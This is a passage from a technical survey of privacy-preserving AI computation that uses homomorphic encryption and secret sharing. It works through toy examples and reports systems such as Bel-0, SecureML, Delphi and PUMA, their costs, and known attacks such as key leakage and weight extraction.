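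Squaring limited how deep such networks could be. Repeatedly squaring a value of 10 gives 10¹⁶ after four squarings, and although the weights in between can scale it down, training becomes unstable. Njungle and colleagues write that early systems remained shallow and had limited accuracy because of such activation functions and the computation bootstrapping requires.

Later systems used CKKS, with better approximations of ReLU and faster bootstrapping. The usual test is running ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier, on photographs 32 pixels wide. Njungle and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues took 2,271 seconds per image in 2022, with 91.31% accuracy, and that Kim and colleagues reduced the time to 255 seconds in 2023. Njungle and colleagues reached 8.86 seconds per image, but only in batches of 512, so a whole batch took about 76 minutes. Their method needed 98.96 GB of memory, compared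 with 370.28 GB for the best earlier batch system. These figures don't apply directly to clinical images, since a chest image 1,024 pixels wide has about a thousand times as many pixels as the test photographs.

### What transformers add

A transformer contains several functions that additions and multiplications cannot compute exactly. Softmax needs exponentials and a division. GELU and SiLU, the smooth curves that replace ReLU in many language models, involve exponentials or similar functions; for example, SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Normalisation keeps the numbers in a layer at a steady size, typically by dividing each by the square root of their average square. At the end, the model must choose a token from a list of scores.

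CKKS systems replace these functions with polynomials, which consist only of additions and multiplications. A polynomial is accurate only over a limited interval. For example, 1 + *z* + *z*²/2 is a good approximation of *e*ᶻ near zero, but at *z* = −5 it gives 8.5 when the right answer is about 0.007. A wider interval needs a polynomial of higher degree. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, use the bound

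*d* ≥ *h*(*C*/*τ*)^(1/*r*),

where *d* is a degree that is sure to suffice, *h* is half the width of the interval, *τ* is the largest error allowed, and *C* and *r* depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the interval doubles the degree. Smooth functions often need less, but a wider interval still costs more.

Language models make this worse because they produce outliers, a few numbers much larger than the rest. Every slot in a ciphertext goes through the same polynomial, so one outlier forces the server to use a wide interval for all of them. Fan and colleagues adopt two remedies from earlier work. Some outliers come from special tokens at the start of the text, so the server processes a fixed public opening in advance, without encryption. Others always appear in the same few positions of a layer's output. The server mixes those positions with the rest, which can turn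 (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), and builds the reverse mixing into the next layer's weights so the result stays the same.

The server can also compute softmax by starting with smaller scores. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. The server first halves the scores to 1 and 0, for which softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring these and dividing each square by their total gives 0.88 and 0.12 again. By repeating this step, the server can handle large scores while approximating the exponential only over a short interval. It can do the division by repeated multiplication. To find 1/*z*, it starts with a guess *y* and replaces it with *y*(2 − *zy*). For *z* = 0.8 and a first guess of 1, this gives 1.2, then 1.248, then almost exactly 1.25.

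Developers choose the intervals by running the unencrypted model on sample text, so an unusual prompt could produce a number outside them. Fan and colleagues found that the intervals for two general text collections mostly agreed, but they added safety margins and out-of-range checks because some positions differed.

The three systems that Lim and colleagues discuss take different approaches. THOR approximates the model's original functions and packs matrices by their diagonals, much as in the small layer above. It runs BERT-base, an early and fairly small transformer, on one graphics processor. Powerformer retrains the model to replace softmax and normalisation with power and linear functions, which need less computation. Tricycle packs data differently so that the server can compute the many matrix products of attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to each other, in one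 batch.

Fan and colleagues first adapted THOR's method to Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion weights. One pass over a 128-token prompt took 1,651.9 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor. The server spent much of that time repeatedly converting the same weights into polynomials. Their own system, Themis, reduced the time to 366.4 seconds by reusing the converted weights and avoiding rearranging the slots between steps.

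A different scheme, TFHE, avoids polynomial approximations. Its bootstrapping can look up the encrypted value in a table while refreshing it, so the server can apply any function whose values fit in the table. But TFHE lacks the packing that makes CKKS fast on linear layers. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) presents TIGER, which uses graphics processors to run many table lookups at once for a language model's nonlinear layers.

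The last difficulty is choosing the next token. The server could send the encrypted scores to the client, which would decrypt them, choose a token and send it back encrypted. This is easy to compute, but the client must stay online until the answer is complete, and it receives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which would help anyone trying to copy the model. If the server chooses, it must find the largest of many thousands of encrypted scores, but CKKS has no comparison operation.

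### Bel-0

Belfort, a spin-off of the cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium, released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts. According to the company's launch statement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), Bel-0 uses eight Nvidia B200 processors, starts to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about a minute.

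Bel-0 is much faster than earlier systems. In *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, Faisal (2026) reports that Sylph, the best academic prototype, runs at 0.083 tokens per second, or one every 12 seconds. Themis needs six minutes for a prompt that Bel-0 processes in about five seconds. Bel-0's eight newer processors explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

The approximations seem to do little harm. According to Faisal, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model in about 85 of 304,061 cases (0.028%). 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) reports that WIRED got wrong answers when it tried the demo, for instance about restaurants in a Brooklyn neighbourhood. With so few tokens changed, these errors are more likely due to the small size of Llama 3.1 8B than to the approximations. Bel-0 also chooses each token under encryption, so the client doesn't have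 to take part.

Published figures for the cost disagree. 4Nieuws, again citing WIRED, reports that Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary language model and is about 70 times slower. Running 70 times slower on eight processors instead of one would cost 560 times as much, so the figure of 600 may compare one user on each system. Faisal repeats the figure of 600 but also compares 2,800 tokens per dollar with 5.6 million for the unencrypted model, a ratio of 2,000. Belfort describes the 2,800 as an estimate for several users sharing one B200, but the preview can serve only one user at a time.

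The preview must therefore cost more than that. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, eight cost $32 an hour and produce about 6,100 tokens an hour, or roughly 190 per dollar. At that price, Bel-0 would be almost 30,000 times as expensive as the unencrypted service, which spreads its costs over many users.

The preview also doesn't protect anyone's prompts, because all users share one secret key and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key is true of the design but not of the preview, and Belfort says that people should use only test data. Users share a key because the evaluation keys are large, about 45 GB for each secret key, and WIRED reported that generating keys takes an hour. Belfort says that testers have already run the system with their own keys.

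A prompt can contain at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The limit exists because the model's encrypted record of earlier tokens grows with every new one and has to stay in the processors' memory. Belfort suggests overnight work such as summarising patient records, and the speed would allow well over a thousand 100-token summaries a day. But 128 tokens is about a paragraph, so most records wouldn't fit.

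Before Bel-0's launch, Lim and colleagues judged existing systems "far from practical deployment". Bel-0 is much faster than those systems, but the judgement still holds for a clinic that wants to use a language model on real records. Belfort plans a model with 27 billion weights for 2027 and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. The 2029 goal depends on chips Belfort has not yet built.

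### Training on encrypted data

Training under encryption is much harder than inference. In inference, the server usually knows the weights, so most of its multiplications involve one encrypted number and one unencrypted number. In training, the weights depend on the client's data, so they must be encrypted too. Each training step also starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the chain of multiplications can be many thousands long.

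At the inference speed of 8.86 seconds per image, one pass over the 50,000 training photographs in the usual ResNet-20 test would take about five days. Two hundred passes, a normal number for training such a network, would take almost three years, not counting the time needed to compute weight updates.

Researchers have therefore worked with much smaller networks. In *SILENZIO*, Sander and Eisenbarth (2025) train multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. The client encrypts its data once and can then go offline, and the server returns an encrypted trained network. Sander and Eisenbarth report that accuracy on standard test datasets is similar to that of ordinary training.

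Silenzio uses TFHE and never handles a number longer than 8 bits, because TFHE is slow on long ones. It represents larger numbers by their remainders. For example, it can represent 39 by its remainders after division by 5, 7 and 8, which are 4, 4 and 7. To multiply by 3, the server multiplies each remainder by 3 and takes the remainder again, which gives 2, 5 and 5, the remainders of 117. When the numbers grow too large for the next step, the server keeps only their leading bits.

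Two earlier systems, FHESGD and Glyph, also trained networks on one server without further help from the client. Like CryptoNets, they ran at about 80 bits of security, which means that the best known attack takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. Sander and Eisenbarth consider this insecure by today's standards. Silenzio has 128 bits, so an attack would take 2⁴⁸ (almost 300 trillion) times as long. Encrypted training at an acceptable level of security therefore takes longer than the earlier systems' running times suggest.

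A client can also avoid most of the encrypted computation by running a public, already trained network on its own machine to turn each scan into a short list of features. It then encrypts the features, and the server trains only a small final model on them. HETAL and BlindTuner, two systems in Sander and Eisenbarth's comparison, do this with 128-bit security. The clinic would need a machine that can run the public network, but not necessarily train it.

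### What the encryption leaves open

HE doesn't stop a server from encrypting a false "clear", as noted earlier. Fan and colleagues and Sander and Eisenbarth assume a semi-honest server that wouldn't try, and Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation. (A later section covers such proofs.)

HE also protects the company's weights less than the clinic's scan. In Themis the server holds the weights unencrypted, as it does in most of the inference systems that Sander and Eisenbarth compare. If the company rents its machines, the cloud operator can read the weights. Existing systems for language models also assume that the client uses a table from the model to turn its tokens into lists of numbers before encrypting them. This is no problem with Llama, whose weights are public, but a company with a secret model would have to give its clients that table.

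The returned ciphertext can reveal weights as well. When the server multiplied (2481, 2300) by 3 in the toy scheme, it got (7443, 6900), and the clinic could find the weight by dividing 7,443 by 2,481. A server can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero with enough noise to hide the traces of the calculation, but this step isn't automatic.

More surprisingly, CKKS can leak the clinic's secret key. The standard security definition for HE covers an attacker who sees ciphertexts but never learns what they decrypt to. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that this is not enough for CKKS, because its decrypted results still contain the noise. Suppose the clinic tells the company that the score came out at 5.03, perhaps as feedback on the model. The company already has the ciphertext (2481, 2300), so it subtracts 503 from 2,300 and learns that 2,481 × *s* ends in 1,797. This equation has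 no noise, and its only solution below 10,000 is the secret key, 37. If the clinic had reported a rounded 5, the same method would have given the wrong key, 7,800.

The real attack works the same way with polynomials, and the recovered key decrypts every scan the clinic has encrypted with it. Clients can prevent the attack by adding new random noise to a result before sharing it, though this makes the result less precise. Reporting only "suspicious" or "clear" also hides the digits used in the attack.

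Sander and Eisenbarth give a similar warning about Silenzio, although TFHE normally rounds its noise away. They say that with the settings they used, a client should not show the trained model or its results to third parties, because this could leak the key. This is a serious restriction for a hospital that wants to share a network with other hospitals after paying to train it.

### The lattice results of November 2026

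LWE and Ring-LWE belong to lattice cryptography, whose hard problems are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ring-LWE uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes computation faster. Cryptographers have long considered both secure against quantum computers.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members received the results two weeks before publication, reviewed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a ring of degree *n* (the number of coefficients in each polynomial), the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. If constants are ignored, a ring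 of degree 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰²⁴.

CIRG found that the algorithm does not threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for encryption and signatures. Breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, whereas older attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical. But CIRG expects improvements soon. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and are slightly faster than exponential. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

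These findings do not settle the question for HE. The new algorithm's advantage grows with the degree *n*. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and increase security by using more polynomials. CKKS uses the same family of rings, but its degree often reaches the tens of thousands, so it lacks the small fixed degree that helps protect the standards. The larger degree alone does not show that the algorithm breaks CKKS. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the modulus, the size of the noise and the number of polynomials also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and HE uses very different values for these from the standards. CIRG gives no estimate for HE parameters, and its estimates for the standards can't be used in place of one.

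Moving HE to unstructured lattices would make it less efficient, because packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext depends on the ring structure. Waiting is also risky, because a provider, or an intruder like those Dragos found, can store encrypted scans today and decrypt them once a good enough attack and a large enough quantum computer exist. A patient's scan may still be sensitive decades from now.

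## Splitting the data between parties: SecureML and Delphi

Secret sharing protects data without relying on lattices. Each piece of a shared number is random, so even a computer with unlimited power could not recover the number from one piece alone. The arithmetic also takes much less computation than homomorphic encryption (HE). But two or more parties must exchange messages throughout the computation, and many designs also require that they never collude.

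### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Suppose two servers, A and B, work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The clinic shares the value 6 by sending 81 to A and 25 to B, which add up to 106, or 6 modulo 100. The company shares a weight of 7 by sending 44 to A and 63 to B.

To add the two values, each server adds its own pieces. A gets 81 + 44 = 125, which becomes 25, and B gets 25 + 63 = 88. Adding 25 and 88 gives 113, which becomes 13, the sum of 6 and 7.

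Multiplication is harder, because the full product (81 + 25)(44 + 63) contains terms such as 81 × 63, and no server has both of those numbers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers *u* and *v* and their product *z*, which the servers hold in shared form before any real data arrives:

| Quantity | Value | A's piece | B's piece |
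|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (from the scan) | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| *w* (weight) | 7 | 44 | 63 |
| *u* | 38 | 12 | 26 |
| *v* | 53 | 71 | 82 |
| *z* = *uv* | 14 | 35 | 79 |

Each server subtracts its piece of *u* from its piece of *x*, and its piece of *v* from its piece of *w*. The servers then show each other the results, which add up to *e* = *x* − *u* = 68 and *f* = *w* − *v* = 54. Neither server knows *u*, so the number 68 fits every possible value of *x* equally well. The product they want is

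*xw* = (*u* + *e*)(*v* + *f*) = *z* + *ev* + *fu* + *ef*.

Both servers know *e* and *f*, so each can work out its part of this sum alone. A computes 35 + 68 × 71 + 54 × 12 + 68 × 54 = 9,183 and keeps 83. B leaves out the last term, which A has already added, and computes 79 + 68 × 82 + 54 × 26 = 7,059, keeping 59. The pieces 83 and 59 add up to 142, whose last two digits are 42, the product of 6 and 7.

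The servers can't reuse *u* to hide a second value *x*′, because they could subtract one published difference from the other and learn *x* − *x*′. A network therefore uses up many triples, and most systems produce them in an offline phase, before the data arrives. The online phase is the work that requires the data.

### Fractions

Weights are usually fractions, but secret sharing works on whole numbers, so the servers use fixed-point numbers. With two decimal places, they store 1.50 as 150 and 2.25 as 225. The product is 33,750, which represents 3.3750 with four decimal places, so they must drop the last two digits to get 337, or 3.37. Without this step, called truncation, the numbers would outgrow the modulus after a few multiplications.

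Earlier systems used a slow protocol to truncate products. Mohassel and Zhang (2017) proved in *SecureML* that each server can truncate its own piece without communication. Suppose the modulus is 1,000,000 and the product 33,750 is split into 412,380 on server A and 621,370 on server B. A drops the last two digits of its piece and keeps 4,123. B subtracts its piece from the modulus to get 378,630 and drops the last two digits to get 3,786. It then subtracts that from the modulus to get 996,214. The new pieces add up to 1,000,337, which is 337 modulo 1,000,000.

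The result can be off by one in the last digit. In rare cases it is completely wrong. In this example, that happens if A's random piece is smaller than the product, which has a probability of about 3%. With 64-bit pieces and 32-bit values, the probability is about one in two billion. Mohassel and Zhang estimate the probability of at least one such failure in a typical training run at around 2⁻¹², or one in 4,000, and they found no loss of accuracy on two datasets.

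### Why a comparison needs other tools

To apply ReLU, the servers need to know whether a number is negative. Modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If A holds 81 and B holds 25, the value is 6. If B holds 15 instead, the value is 96, which stands for −4. A's piece is the same in both cases, so the sign depends on the sum of the two pieces, including every carry between digits. The servers need to add their pieces in binary and read the top bit without seeing the sum. They usually do this with oblivious transfer and garbled circuits.

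In an oblivious transfer (OT), a sender has two messages and a receiver chooses one of them. The receiver learns nothing about the other message, and the sender doesn't learn which message the receiver chose. In a simple version for semi-honest parties, the receiver sends two public keys but has the secret key for only one. The sender encrypts one message with each key, and the receiver can decrypt only the message it chose.

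Public-key encryption is slow, and a network may need many millions of transfers. Mann, Weinert and colleagues describe two improvements in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*. OT extension turns a small, fixed number of public-key transfers into a very large number of faster ones. Silent OT also cuts traffic to about a tenth of a bit per transfer when the parties produce ten million transfers at once, but these transfers carry random messages that the parties must later adapt to their data.

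A garbled circuit lets two parties evaluate a circuit of logic gates without seeing the values inside it. Andrew Yao introduced the method in the 1980s. One party, the garbler, gives every wire in the circuit two long random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. For each of the four possible pairs of inputs, the garbler encrypts the correct output label with the two matching input labels, then shuffles the four results. The other party, the evaluator, has one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt exactly one of the four results. This gives it one output label, but it can't tell whether that label means 0 or 1. It uses the label in the next gate and continues through the circuit until the end, where the garbler lets it decode the final output.

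The evaluator also needs labels for its own input bits. It gets them through oblivious transfer, because asking for them directly would reveal the bits. The garbler offers both labels for a wire, and the evaluator picks the one that matches its bit.

All this encryption makes garbled circuits large. By Mohassel and Zhang's formula, comparing one 64-bit number with two thresholds takes 127 AND gates and about 4 kilobytes of traffic, roughly 500 times the size of the number.

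The parties can instead share every bit and evaluate each AND gate with a Beaver triple made of bits. This approach, called GMW after Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, sends much less data. However, the parties must exchange messages for each successive layer of gates, whereas a garbled circuit needs only one round.

### SecureML: training between two servers

SecureML was the first system to train neural networks on secret-shared data. The data owners, such as hospitals, split their records into shares, one for each of two servers, and can then go offline. The servers train a network and either send the owners the shares of the trained weights or keep the shares to make predictions on secret-shared inputs.

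Training means repeating one small calculation, a step of gradient descent. Take a model with no hidden layers whose weights are (0.5, 0.5), and a training example (1, 2) whose correct answer is 3. The model predicts 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so its error is −1.5. The step multiplies the error by each input, which gives (−1.5, −3), scales the result by a learning rate of 1/8, and subtracts it from the weights. The new weights are (0.6875, 0.875), and the prediction rises to about 2.44. For a batch *B* of examples, with inputs *X* and correct answers *Y*, the rule is

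*w* ← *w* − (*α*/|*B*|) *X*ᵀ(*Xw* − *Y*),

where *α*/|*B*| is the learning rate divided by the number of examples in the batch.

The servers can do all of this with the operations described above. They multiply their pieces of *X* and *w* using a triple made of whole matrices, and each subtracts its pieces of *Y*. They then multiply the errors by *X*ᵀ with another triple and truncate. SecureML makes *α*/|*B*| a power of two, so scaling by it only means dropping a few more bits. Neither server ever sees the weights, predictions or errors.

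The matrix triples greatly reduce traffic. Because the training data never changes, the servers can mask it and exchange it once, before the first step. After that, they exchange only masked weights and masked errors. For a linear model, each server sends little more data in total than the size of the dataset and does about twice as much arithmetic as ordinary training.

A neural network also needs nonlinear functions. SecureML computes ReLU with a garbled circuit that adds the two pieces and outputs the top bit. The same bit gives the slope of ReLU, which the backward pass needs during training. For the final layer, Mohassel and Zhang replaced softmax with a simpler rule that sets negative scores to zero and then divides each score by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 become 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

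SecureML also replaced the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 used in two-class models. The replacement is 0 below −1/2, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 above 1/2. On handwritten digits it gave 98.62% accuracy, compared with 98.64% for the logistic function. A polynomial of degree 2 gave only 42.17%, because its ends keep growing instead of levelling off, and it took a polynomial of degree 10 to reach 98.54%. Comparisons are slow under secret sharing, but here using two of them was better than evaluating a high-degree polynomial.

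### What SecureML's training times include

Mohassel and Zhang trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on 60,000 digits. It has about 118,000 weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bel-0 runs, has almost 70,000 times as many. The two servers were Amazon machines in the same region, with a delay of 0.17 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second:

| Hidden-layer function | Who makes the triples | Offline | Online | Accuracy |
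|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Servers | about 290,000 s | 4,240 s | 93.4% |
| Square | Servers | about 320,000 s | 653 s | 93.1% |
| ReLU | Clients | 14,951 s | 10,332 s | 93.4% |
| Square | Clients | 16,784 s | 4,260 s | 93.1% |

Ordinary training of the same network with softmax reached 94.5%. The fastest online phase takes 653 seconds, but the offline phase before it takes nearly four days. If the data owners make the triples, the whole run takes six or seven hours. This is faster because someone who knows *u* and *v* can multiply them directly, while two servers that must not know them need HE or oblivious transfer. But a hospital that made the triples could help a dishonest server unmask the weights during training, so this version is secure only if no client colludes with a server.

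Whether HE or oblivious transfer makes triples faster depends on the network. For a linear model with 10,000 examples of 1,000 features each, oblivious transfer took 80 seconds on the fast network and HE took 1,601. But oblivious transfer sent 19 gigabytes for a 76-megabyte dataset, while HE sent 100 megabytes. When the servers were on opposite coasts of the United States, with 9 megabytes per second of bandwidth and a 72-millisecond delay, oblivious transfer took 4,097 seconds and HE took 1,627.

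Training a neural network was not practical over the slower network connection. Each training step took about 30 seconds online and 2,200 seconds offline, so the run of about 7,000 steps would have taken roughly six months.

### A third server

Adding a third server removes the need for triples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses replicated secret sharing, which splits a number into three pieces and gives each server two of them, so any two servers together have all three.

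Suppose 6 is split into 20 + 35 + 51 and 7 into 44 + 90 + 73, again modulo 100. Their product has nine terms, and at least one server has both factors of each term. The first server has 20 and 35 from the first number and 44 and 90 from the second. It computes 20 × 44 + 35 × 44 + 20 × 90 = 4,220 and keeps the remainder, 20. The other two servers each compute three terms in the same way and get 95 and 27. The three results add up to 142, which is 42 modulo 100. Each server then adds a random mask to its result and sends the masked number to a neighbour, so that every server again has two pieces.

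Adding a third server eliminates most of the offline work that dominated SecureML's running time. Researchers have since trained convolutional networks across three servers to over 99% accuracy on the same handwritten digits. However, any two of the three servers can now recover everything by colluding, which makes three possible colluding pairs instead of one.

### Delphi: inference between client and model owner

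A clinic and a company can also run the protocol between themselves, with no outside server. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system for image classifiers. The clinic keeps its scan and the company keeps its weights. If the company gave the clinic its weights, it would also leak information about the training data, as Mishra and colleagues point out in the slides for their talk.

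Delphi uses HE only in the offline phase, before there is any scan. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 3. The clinic picks a random mask *r* = 81, encrypts it and sends it to the company. The company multiplies the ciphertext by 3, subtracts its own random number *s* = 47 and returns the result. The clinic decrypts 3 × 81 − 47 = 196 and keeps the last two digits, 96.

When the scan arrives with the value 6, the clinic sends 6 − 81, which is 25 modulo 100. The company computes 3 × 25 + 47 = 122 and keeps 22. The clinic's 96 and the company's 22 add up to 118, which is 18 modulo 100, the same as 3 × 6. The online phase of this layer takes one short message and ordinary arithmetic, so it runs almost as fast as an unprotected layer.

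The company also prepares a garbled circuit for every ReLU in advance. The clinic's piece, 96, doesn't depend on the scan, so the clinic can fetch the labels for it by oblivious transfer in the offline phase. Online, the company sends the labels for its own piece, 22, and the clinic evaluates the circuit. The circuit adds the two pieces, applies ReLU and subtracts the clinic's random mask for the next layer. The clinic sends the masked result to the company, and the next layer starts the same way.

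Garbled circuits still take up most of the online time, so Delphi replaces some ReLUs with quadratic polynomials, which need only a Beaver triple. Too many replacements make the network inaccurate or hard to train, so Delphi's planner tries different combinations and retrains the network to balance speed and accuracy. With quadratics in 26 of the 31 ReLU layers of the ResNet-32 classifier, a prediction on a small photograph took 3.8 seconds online, and accuracy was 65.7% on a test with 100 classes. The five remaining ReLU layers took up to 82% of the online time.

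Mishra and colleagues report that Delphi answers 22 times faster than the best earlier system. But the clinic and the company must repeat the offline phase for every scan, because the masks and garbled circuits can be used only once. A clinic that sees patients during the day could prepare overnight, but a service that is busy around the clock has no idle time for this, so the total time for both phases matters more than the online time.

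### SecONNds

Later systems made comparisons efficient enough to keep every ReLU. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) uses the GMW method with bit triples from silent OT in place of garbled circuits, and HE for the linear layers. It ran SqueezeNet, a compact classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, in 2.8 seconds with a graphics processor on the server and 3.6 seconds without one. The two parties exchanged 420 mebibytes per image, which would take 35 seconds to send over an office connection of 100 megabits per second.

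Balla also explains why such systems mix methods. For a layer that multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights, GMW needs a triple for each of the million multiplications, and a garbled circuit is even larger. With HE, the parties exchange only the encrypted inputs and outputs, about a thousand numbers each way, and the server does nearly all the work. GMW and garbled circuits require roughly equal effort from both parties, so a clinic that used them for everything would outsource little of its computation.

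### Language models

PUMA was the first system to run a language model with 7 billion weights under MPC. With the computation split between three servers, it took about five minutes to produce one token from LLaMA-7B. Bel-0 is about 500 times faster with a similar model, but it uses eight of the newest graphics processors. PUMA also hides the weights from all three servers.

PUMA runs existing models without retraining because its approximations are close to the original functions. GELU, a smooth curve, is almost 0 for inputs below −4 and almost equal to its input above 3. Between those points PUMA uses two polynomials, of degrees 3 and 6, and its largest error is about 0.014. The servers compute both polynomials for every number, then use three secret comparisons to select the result, so no server learns which piece of the curve applied.

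For softmax, the servers first subtract the largest score from all the others, which leaves the result unchanged but makes every exponent negative. PUMA then replaces *e*ᶻ with 0 if *z* is below −14 and otherwise with

(1 + *z*/32)³²,

which takes five successive squarings. At *z* = −5 this gives 0.0044, and the right answer is 0.0067.

Two-party systems for language models, such as Iron and BumbleBee, need no third server but send more data. *SecMoE* (2026) reduces this traffic by a factor of 1.8 to 29.8 compared with those two systems, partly by secretly selecting the right piece of a piecewise polynomial before computing, so that the parties evaluate one polynomial instead of several. It also handles mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks depends on the prompt, so the protocol must hide that choice too.

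*FuseFSS* (2026) instead uses function secret sharing, which splits a function between two servers, not just the data. Each server gets a key, applies it to a masked number that both can see, and obtains a piece of the answer. A comparison then takes very little communication, but the keys are large and work only once. BERT-large is a model with about 340 million weights that reads text but doesn't generate it. In FuseFSS, with one workstation graphics processor per server, it processed 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds, and the servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes.

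The 3.0 seconds do not include generating or delivering the keys, which take up 37 gigabytes for each inference. Generating them took 2.5 seconds, and delivering them at 1 gigabyte per second would take another 37 seconds. *FuseFSS* also estimates times for a long-distance network with a bandwidth of 400 megabytes per second and a delay of 4 milliseconds. The coast-to-coast connection in the SecureML tests transferred data 44 times more slowly, so the online traffic alone would take more than four minutes over it.

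Besides limited bandwidth, network delay also slows the computation, because the servers must wait for each round of messages to arrive. Faster processors would not shorten this wait. If a language model has 32 layers and the servers exchange 40 rounds of messages per layer, each token takes 1,280 rounds. The waiting adds up to about 0.2 seconds per token when the delay per round is 0.17 milliseconds, and to about 92 seconds when it is 72 milliseconds.

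*Maverick* (2026) outsources only a language model's linear operations, which it hides with masks computed in advance. In a data centre, it produces tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, another system from the same period. *Maverick* still lists reducing the number of rounds as future work.

Reported speeds for these systems are hard to compare. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems in their review and found only one pair with directly comparable results. In that pair, one system was a deliberate reimplementation of the other's benchmark. The other pairs differ in their security guarantees, in what they count as part of the running time, or in how closely they follow the original model. Protocol improvements contributed to the reported speed-ups in 49 of the systems, but a smaller model, a faster machine or a different way of counting always accounted for part of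 the gain.

Model size is a clearer measure, and it has stopped growing. The largest model in the review has 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion would need terabytes of communication just for its one-time setup.

### Who keeps the servers apart

The company in the running example, which rents its machines, can split its weights between two cloud operators so that neither can read them. HE usually doesn't hide the weights from the operator. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (Li, Chow and colleagues, 2020) describes such a two-server system. The client splits its query between the same two servers and needn't take part in the computation. The paper reports that the system answers 122 times faster than SecureML on handwritten digits.

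The two operators could still pool their pieces, but Li, Chow and colleagues argue that most providers would rather protect their reputation. However, if the operators followed the protocol, saved everything they received and compared records years later, customers would have no way to detect it.

The scheme fails if both servers have the same owner, because an administrator with access to both can combine the pieces alone. Using two companies in the same country is better, but a single court could order both to hand over their pieces. Mohassel and Zhang suggest placing the servers in different countries under separate administration, for example within an international organisation that has to comply with several privacy laws. This protects against a court in one country, but offers less protection against the organisation's head office.

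Separating the servers also slows the computation. The fastest results come from machines in the same building or region, which often means the same cloud company. Mohassel and Zhang note that payment networks already have fast dedicated links between separate firms. Such links can keep independently run servers fast, but most clinics and model developers don't have them.

Two servers can still improve on the plain outsourcing that Dragos tested, because an intruder has to break into both to recover the data. If the chance of a successful break-in is 5% at each operator and the two are independent, the chance of breaking into both is 0.25%. It would be higher if both ran the same flawed software. Deletion also works better than it does with one provider. If either operator keeps its promise to delete its pieces after each request, the other's records become useless.

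A third party can also collude with the client to steal the weights. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) considers a company that places its network on a hired server, which computes on the client's encrypted data. The server could encrypt the weights with the client's key and return them in place of the answer. The company cannot read the reply, so it would not notice. If the company checked every reply before it went out, it would learn the client's results.

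Delphi avoids the risk of collusion between servers, because the clinic is one of the two parties and won't help anyone read its own scan. But the clinic has to stay online, exchange large amounts of data and do part of the computation. The company also has to trust the clinic to follow the protocol.

### Clients that break the rules

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that this trust is misplaced. A company has a reputation to protect, but it may have thousands of clients, many of them anonymous, and any of them could run modified software. The paper's attack works on many protocols in which the client holds a piece of every intermediate value, including SecureML's and Delphi's.

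Suppose the true value before a ReLU is −3. If both parties follow the protocol, the ReLU turns it into 0. A dishonest client adds 1,000 to its piece, so the shared value becomes 997. The ReLU leaves 997 unchanged, and the client then subtracts 1,000 from its piece of the result. The value is −3 again, so the ReLU has had no effect.

If the client does this everywhere, the whole network becomes linear, and the client can find its weights by solving simple equations. The client can instead subtract 1,000 to make every ReLU output 0, then add 1 to a single input of the last layer. The answer is then one column of that layer's weights, plus any constant terms.

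This attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best method that uses only the model's answers (a later section covers such methods). According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues' slides, it also recovers the weights exactly instead of approximately, and they tested it on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier method handled. A company that uses a semi-honest protocol to protect its clients' data could therefore make its own weights easier to steal than if it offered an unprotected service.

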